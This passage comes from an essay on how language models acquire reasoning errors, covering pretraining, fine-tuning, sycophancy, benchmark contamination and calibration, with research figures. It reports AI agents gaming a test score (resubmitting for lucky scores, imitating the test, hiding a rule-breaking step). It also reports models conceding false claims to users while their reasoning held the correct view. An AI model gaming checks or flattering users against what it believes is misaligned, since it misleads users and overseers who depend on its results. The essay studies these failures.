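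Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers never saw how their ideas had scored and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

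The experiment supports Omohundro's expectation that AI could find and repair faults quickly and cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. But people had chosen the faults, built the tests and decided what counted as a perfect score. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the results did not carry over to others.

Some agents also tried to raise the score without fixing the fault. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded about 38 (2.4%) in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some made training data that imitated the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. A system that repaired itself according to a score could go wrong in the same way, and would then wrongly treat the error as removed.

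### Errors that nobody has measured

A system must judge what is wrong and which remedy is promising before it can repair a fault that has no test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined a related ability by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50% and could easily score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so the best model's score was around the top of the range expected from chance.

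*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a much larger test, which compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in four areas of computing. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics a field was working on, but worse at turning them into the specific approaches researchers went on to pursue. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that the test didn't unfairly penalise original ideas, even though it rewards proposals that resemble human work.

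Neither test required models to find errors in their own reasoning, and a system may not need good taste in research to find some of them. It can look for contradictions among its answers without knowing the correct ones. It could answer the mammography question once with percentages and once with counts, or estimate the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers in separate sessions, and treat any contradiction as an error to fix. This would find many errors that nobody had thought to measure.

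A system that checked its answers for consistency would miss an error that affected them all equally. If it always overestimated the chance of rain by the same amount, it could be perfectly consistent and would need weather records to discover the problem. Evidence about a forecast of tomorrow's weather arrives in a day, but evidence about whether a research plan is sound may take years, and until then the system can judge the plan only by its own standards. If those standards contain the same error as its reasoning, it will accept the error and may pass it on to the systems it trains.

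## Errors learned by predicting human text

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people write, including their common mistakes. But people have also written textbooks, corrections and long arguments about mistakes, so a model might learn from all this text to reason better than most of the people who wrote it.

### Why good predictions include mistakes

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that really came next, so the penalty is small if that probability was high and very large if it was close to zero. Take the puzzle about the bat and the ball, and suppose that 60 out of 100 writers say the ball costs 10 cents, while 40 give the right answer, 5 cents. The average penalty depends on how the model divides its confidence:

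| Probability given to "10 cents" | Probability given to "5 cents" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.85 |
| 1% | 99% | 2.77 |

The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the text. A model that is almost certain of the right answer gets the highest penalty of the three.

A model can predict more accurately still by using the context. If the wrong answers mostly come from people who have just seen the puzzle on a forum, and the right ones from psychology textbooks, a model that can distinguish these sources will predict nearly every answer. To do that, it has to be able to produce both answers. Textbooks often print the two together and explain which is wrong, so the model can learn the mistake and the correction from the same page. A pretrained model's answer to the puzzle therefore depends on the preceding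 text. Developers later fine-tune the model to continue as a knowledgeable assistant would.

A model that predicts human text and always gives the most probable answer also filters out people's noise but exaggerates the biases that most of them share. Suppose 40% of people get a sum right and the other 60% give thirty different wrong answers, 2% each. The model will be right every time, although most people were wrong. If the 60% all make the same mistake, however, the model will be wrong every time.

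### When a model fails to learn a correction

How often a claim appears in a model's training text affects whether the model repeats it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining language models on text that contained plausible false statements. When the false version of a claim made up 50% to 100% of the mix, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from right to wrong, while their general performance held up.

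A model may learn an error even when the text containing it also corrects it. *Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it on documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the story was false. The model treated the invented claims as true in 2.5% of its answers before this training and 88.6% afterwards. When the researchers put the same documents in the model's prompt instead, it treated the claims as false.

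The result is alarming if ordinary pretraining works the same way, because every book of common misconceptions would then teach them to models. In a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter asked whether a model would believe the plot of a novel if no text said the events were invented. Models are trained on a lot of fiction and usually distinguish it from fact, which suggests that varied text protects them. For a famous error like the one about Linda, the training data also includes many independent explanations of why the popular answer is wrong, not only warnings attached to the error itself.

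### Early findings and what happened to them

The first researchers to give psychologists' tests to language models found that the models made many of the same errors as people. In 2022, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a series of classic problems, and it chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. In the same year, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported "content effects", in which the subject of an argument affects judgments of its logic. For example, people often accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true. Replacing "roses" with "cats" shows that the argument is invalid. The models had the same weakness, and like people they did better on Wason's cards when the rule was realistic.

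*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Errors became rarer as the models grew, and GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the problems correctly. Another 2023 study still found anchoring and loss aversion in GPT-3.5. In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that many wrong answers did not reflect the human biases the problems were designed to reveal. Some models reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer, or made arithmetic mistakes.

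Avena and colleagues repeated classic tests on the models sold in early 2026 and found that they no longer made the errors reported in earlier studies. The models may have become better at probability, or their training data may have included the answers.

### Tracing biases to pretraining

Testing a finished model's answers isn't enough to tell whether a bias came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because the model has been through both. To separate their effects, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and replies. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had used Flan, which draws on more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues ran each combination of model and collection three times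 with different random settings. Models that share a pretrained base should have similar biases if the biases come from pretraining, while models that share instructions should have similar biases if they come from the instructions.

They measured 32 biases, each by comparing the answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, one version asked what percentage to allocate for some purpose, and the other first asked whether it should be more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant a bias in the direction usually found in people. Each model then had a profile of 32 scores, and the researchers calculated how far apart the profiles were:

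| How models are grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained base | 1.183 | 1.327 | 11% |
| By instructions | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

Pretraining therefore matters about three times as much as the instructions by this measure, but a gap of 11% is modest, and much of a model's profile follows neither, partly because of chance. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on its original instructions and averaged three runs, the profiles correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own versions. Some of that mismatch will come from the researchers' fine-tuning method, which saves computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network. They found the same grouping by pretraining in fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

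It would be natural to conclude that models copy their biases from human text, but the scores before and after the developers' fine-tuning fit this poorly:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special weight on certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Swayed by believable conclusions (valid arguments) | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Swayed by believable conclusions (invalid arguments) | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

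Both models learned from human text, yet on two of the three biases OLMo leaned the opposite way from people. Most of the crossed models kept the direction of their pretrained base. The pretrained models showed hardly any bias, so Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency which fine-tuning brings out. That is plausible, but they inferred the tendency rather than observing it. OLMo and T5 also have different network designs, which could account for some of what they attribute to pretraining. All four models are small and old by current standards, so the result is better evidence about where biases can come from than about how biased today's models are.

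### Errors that people don't make

Predicting text can also produce errors that have no human counterpart. Goodman and co-authors (2026) survey reasoning failures and distinguish those that stem from a model's basic design from those confined to particular uses. Two of the best-known examples come from the way models learn to predict.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely one, even though the cipher works the same way for both.

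Bayes' rule helps explain this. Suppose a coded message says "the cat sat on the hat". A model's imperfect decoding of the letters might favour "hat" over "mat" by 20 to 1, while "mat" is 100 times as common at the end of that sentence. Combining these gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of "mat", so the model will probably answer wrongly. If both words were equally common, it would choose "hat" with about 95% confidence. Relying on what is common makes sense when the evidence is unclear, and it's how people read past misprints. But a cipher's letters determine the message, and a person who works through them with a pencil decodes an odd sentence as reliably as an ordinary one.

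The other example is the reversal curse, which Lin, Fu and colleagues describe in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* as models' difficulty in concluding "B is A" after training on "A is B". In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the mother in only 33%. A person who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer might also hesitate over the reverse question, but would be very unlikely to say they knew nothing about her.

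The asymmetry arises because training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes the network more likely to produce her name after his, but not his name after hers. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can answer questions about it in either direction, so the problem is in how it stores facts, not in how it interprets "is".

Text about AI can cause another kind of error. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested whether a model behaves as it predicts the character with its name would. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents saying that a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true, but much less so if the belief would harm a user. It didn't do so at all when the belief was instead described in its prompt.

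Models also seem to learn about themselves from descriptions of older models. In a quick experiment for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the newest Claude and OpenAI models about themselves without the hidden instructions that usually tell them their name. The models knew their family but not their version, and they underestimated their abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability. They barely changed their estimates after being able to search the web and test themselves. Variengien suspects that this is because the text they learned from describes earlier systems. Their underestimates are the opposite of the human tendency to overrate oneself.

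### How long the findings last

Most published findings about language models concern systems that few people still use. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) is the most systematic check of whether such findings still hold. Queen and Zou repeated the original tests for 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. The models included large and small ones, with and without publicly downloadable weights. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and used it to estimate the size of the effect at the end of September 2026.

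They compared this with the effect size in the original paper and counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the effect was left. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, so this finding expires once the trend falls to 11%. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference.

| Verdict | Findings | What they concern |
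|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Counting letters in a word, arithmetic in other number bases, finding facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, questions that combine two facts, instructions spread over several messages, some social biases, preferring longer answers when judging, errors on specialist subjects, falling for prompts designed to get round safeguards |
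| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own work when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer held, nor did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Of the ten about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or grew stronger. The errors that faded fastest were mostly on questions with a definite right answer, such as the number of r's in "strawberry", while those that lasted tend to be on questions without one. For example, a request for a random number has no correct reply. People have favourite numbers when asked for one, so a model that learns to predict what people write will have favourites too.

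Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report in the Russian magazine TechInsider, gives more detail on the timing. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and those that expired took about 16 months on average. Two years after publication, about 60% of the effects were still noticeable. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic a month and a half after researchers described the problem, but they kept describing Black women as "resilient" for more than three years.

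Among the errors that people don't make, the reversal curse is therefore weaker but still present. Queen and Zou's results suggest that models have overcome some weaknesses related to the ones McCoy found. Models used to make mistakes when counting letters and calculating in unusual number bases, and these mistakes, like McCoy's, occurred when the task or the answer was rare in text. Models depended on familiar wording for longer, as the tests on disguised puzzles below show.

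Scientific publishing is slow enough to hide these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the typical model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. Of the studies published in 2026, 69% tested models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

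Queen and Zou's percentages describe famous findings, which may not be typical. Developers read these papers too, and a widely mocked weakness is an obvious one to fix. Once a test is public, the test and discussions of it also become part of the text that later models learn from. A finding can therefore stop holding for newer models because they are more capable, or because they have learned that particular test.

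### Remembering the answer

Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Classic puzzles such as the Linda problem and Wason's card task are an extreme case, since thousands of texts explain them. One remedy is to change a puzzle's story but keep its structure, so that a model that has only memorised the original will fail. In 2024, Bowen Jiang and colleagues concluded from such tests that models often succeeded by recognising the wording.

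In a more recent version, Avena and colleagues (2026) tested four Western models (ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3) and four Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5, Kimi 2.5 and Qwen 3.5), each with and without an explicit reasoning stage. The models answered 50 standard probability exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems, in which the obvious approach leads to a wrong answer. Some of the 20 were little known or new, and the researchers had reworded the famous ones. Each model tried each problem four times. The models averaged 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, scoring 0.84.

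They also compared famous paradoxes in their usual wording with disguised versions. Nearly all the models solved the usual versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox, but did more than 20% worse on average on the disguised ones. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognized the disguised puzzles and named the originals.

One of the changed problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire would pay a fortune for. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He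 opens another door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both of the other doors have one, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

In six such games, the contestant picks each prize twice on average. In the two where the contestant picks the valuable sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. In the two where the contestant picks the ordinary sheep, the host reveals the valuable one, which didn't happen here. In the two where the contestant picks the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep once on average. The host therefore reveals the ordinary sheep in three games, and in two of those the valuable sheep is behind the contestant's own door, so it's better to stay. Several models answered "switch" because they had learned the correction to a famous human error so well that they applied it where it was wrong.

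Avena and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". The models kept most of their accuracy on the disguised problems, and a model that only remembered answers would have failed almost all of them. The researchers acknowledge that models can also do advanced mathematics. They didn't give the problems to people, who would probably have found the 20 counterintuitive ones very hard. People's success on Wason's cards also depends heavily on the story. The study does establish that a perfect score on the famous version of a puzzle overstates how well a model handles the principle behind it. Stronger models released since then may depend less on wording.

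*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) illustrates what happens without such precautions. Vitali and Banaji gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an experiment that Cao and colleagues had published in 2019, with almost the same wording. In the experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models first estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. After being told that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery, they estimated it again. They also estimated how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji applied Bayes' rule to each model's own figures to calculate what its second estimate should have been.

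Both models came close, as had the 294 people in the original. But in at least 99% of sessions they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and the second estimate should be 100%. Claude gave 100% in all 210 sessions in which it had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but typically gave 95% when that question came last. The order also affected people, but less.

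In another experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant and then judged "Person X", who had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and considered the man more likely to be a doctor. People typically rated Person X 3 or 4 out of 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o typically gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning.

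The charge is doubtful when it comes to accuracy. If no nurses perform surgery, as the models had said in the first experiment, then both the man and the woman must be doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' harshness also doesn't look like a simple copy of human attitudes, because people were more lenient when Person X made the same judgment about butchers or construction workers, while the models condemned it just as strongly. The models may have learned a general rule against judging by sex, perhaps during fine-tuning. The wording came from a published experiment, so the study can't rule out that the models had read about it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were well over a year old when the results appeared.

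A model that had memorised an exam's answer key would repeat the key's mistakes, so those mistakes offer another way to tell memory from reasoning. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have used for years to compare models. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of the 69 disputed questions, the published answer was wrong on 63 and the models' shared answer was right on 61. The models did better on those questions than the people who wrote the key, even though the key has been public for years. The comparison doesn't measure how often all twelve models repeated a wrong published answer, because nobody would have disputed those questions.

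## Errors added by training on human approval

A pretrained model imitates what people write. Developers then fine-tune it to give answers people like, which aren't always the most accurate ones. People may prefer an answer that agrees with them or sounds confident, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit in the model. The best-studied result is sycophancy, which here mostly means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

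### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training on approval usually starts with people comparing two replies to the same message and picking the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The usual reward model assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

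P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that people choose a reply that agrees over one that corrects the mistake 55% of the time. The agreeing reply then scores about 0.2 higher, since ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows if the training does exactly what it is meant to do:

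Odds of agreeing afterwards = odds before × e^(β × score difference)

Here β is larger the harder the developers push for high scores. If β is 10, the odds of agreeing rise about 7.4 times:

| Chance of agreeing before training | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |

A small majority of the raters preferred agreement with the user, and training made the model agree in a large majority of cases. If 55% of people had preferred the correction, the same training would have cut agreement from 50% to 12%. A model that was nearly certain to correct the user before training changes much less, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

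Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each question they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the formula predicts.

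Raters may choose a reply that agrees with a user's mistake because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Pretrained models are already sycophantic, so training on approval is not the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families, ranging from pretrained to released. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence raised the probability of B. Every pretrained model shifted towards the suggested answer, and the shift was larger when the suggestion came from a professor than from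 a stranger who is usually wrong. Simply noting that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so much of the shift was not deference to anyone.

After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been surest of. When the user named a wrong answer instead, the fine-tuned models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most after training on examples of good replies, and then gave in less after training on preferences.

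*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that most of the 30 models it studied already gave in to users' objections before fine-tuning. The researchers followed the models from pretraining to release, testing 741 versions in all on short moral stories, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user dispute it. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of dropping the verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points after 2,000 more steps on a mix that included instructions. Fine-tuning then raised the average effect in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points, but it largely determined which questions a model gave in on.

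Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. A model has less reason to keep a verdict that someone else wrote for it than an answer it produced itself, and moral questions leave more room for doubt than factual ones. Developers also now include instructions and replies in late pretraining, so a "pretrained" model may already have learned something about how assistants behave. Training on approval can strengthen or weaken sycophancy, but it is not the only source of it.

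### How sycophantic current models are

The broadest recent survey is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages, in which a user described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and said which way they were leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend among models released since 2024, and their sample included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

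They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made such decisions with or without a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they used it than if they didn't. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted the reverse. The chatbot still supplied useful facts and some counterarguments, and people may have discounted its flattery. A version the researchers told to be more sycophantic brought people's views together less, and users liked it slightly less.

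One-sided advice is milder than agreeing to something false. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested the latter by having one model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse only when the model stated the user's false belief as a general truth, or had failed to correct it in its first reply:

| Model | Wrong from the start | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns (stereotypes) |
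|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The first three columns concern factual mistakes, and the last concerns questions that assumed a stereotype. Appeals to emotion worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logic. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so these rates show what pressure can do more than what usually happens. Even so, while Queen and Zou's shelf-life study lists giving up a right answer when challenged among the weaknesses that have faded, the five-turn results suggest that it has faded only when the challenge is brief.

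A model's rank for sycophancy also depends on the kind of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often models changed their verdicts on moral stories. GPT-5 mini's rate rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when the user expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points with the opposite opinion and 22 with doubt. Across ten models, the two rankings were almost unrelated. They also point out that some changes are improvements. Given arithmetic problems with known answers, one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any new work.

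### Whether giving in is irrational

Tang and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors respond to metal, but agreed with the user at the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned to include a correction, but the reply didn't contain one. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still included the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases where the model gave in to the user.

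If a model in this position aims at approval, it deceives the user by conceding but makes no epistemic or instrumental error, because it keeps an accurate belief and says what serves its goal. If it aims to inform the user, conceding is an instrumental error. The training history doesn't establish which goal the model has, because rewarding a model for approval doesn't guarantee that approval becomes its goal. Stating the correct position in its reasoning is also imperfect evidence that the model believes it, since a model can write down a claim while coming to doubt it.

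In other cases a model may really change its estimate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four recent GPT and Claude models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often the more accurate the source was said to be. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually followed the source.

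The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's mistake about as often as before. This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, at least in short exchanges. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a habit learned from raters could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

On this account the model is right to take the user's claim into account but gives it too much weight. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and the user, who is right about such questions 80% of the time, disagrees. If the two judge independently, Bayes' rule gives:

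P(model's answer is right) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

The model should become less confident but keep its answer, because switching would make sense only if the user were right more than 95% of the time. Repeating an objection also adds little evidence, so a model that becomes less sure with every repetition is making an epistemic error, whatever its goals, by counting the same evidence many times.

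### What happens when developers suppress it

If sycophancy is partly misplaced updating, training a model to stand firm could also make it ignore good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found signs of this in a test where half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also learned less from credible sources. Telling models not to be swayed by users also made them less responsive to other sources.

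Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist user pressure on a set of fact-checking questions. After training, the model dropped a right answer 33 percentage points less often when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence. But it also corrected a wrong answer 54 points less often after reading a relevant passage.

Training the model on both skills together made it give in 26 points less often and correct its mistakes slightly more often than before. Across four models and four sets of questions, joint training improved both skills in 9 of the 16 combinations. The models were small, and developers of larger ones may do better. But a test that only counts how often a model changes its answer would give a stubborn model a good score, even though it is no more rational than a sycophantic one.

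### When guessing pays

Training on approval can also reward unwarranted confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research showing that reward models often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong add to the problem, because a guess never scores below "I don't know".

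Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn nothing. For a model that has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

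p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, the same as in the earlier test example (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). The expected score is then 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and −0.2 for one that is 70% sure.

The rule can reverse a ranking. Take two models with the same knowledge, each with a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 20% chance on another 40. One always answers, and the other answers only when it is more than 75% sure:

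| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Answers when more than 75% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Developers who use the usual score to choose between versions of a model will pick the one that makes almost twelve times as many false statements. Guessing becomes an error when the model keeps guessing with a user who would rather hear that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

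Some of these mistakes begin in pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory implies that a well-calibrated pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But a model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

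Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, probably because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after fine-tuning, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They grouped the models' answers by confidence and measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right. For example, if a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

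| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6.2 | 42.1 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Fine-tuning itself caused most of the loss of calibration, and the conversational format added a little more. The larger model in each family ended up better calibrated than the smaller one, so the leading models may be better calibrated than these six, which date from 2024 and 2025.

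The format matters because of what the researchers call ownership bias. They showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own, depending on how they expressed their confidence. Models can evidently trust their own answers too much and still drop them when a user objects, since Yao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made models favour their answers more strongly and give in more readily.

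Fine-tuning doesn't have to harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of one small model on the same tasks, which included judging their own answers. Training on correct examples lowered the calibration error to 3.4 points, while reinforcement learning barely changed it, leaving it at 13.5.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward instead. Their models stated a confidence with each answer. A right answer earned one point, and every answer lost the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it states 100%, so it scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. This reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Overconfidence of this kind therefore results from what developers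 reward, and they know at least one way to reduce it.

### Biases that fine-tuning enlarges

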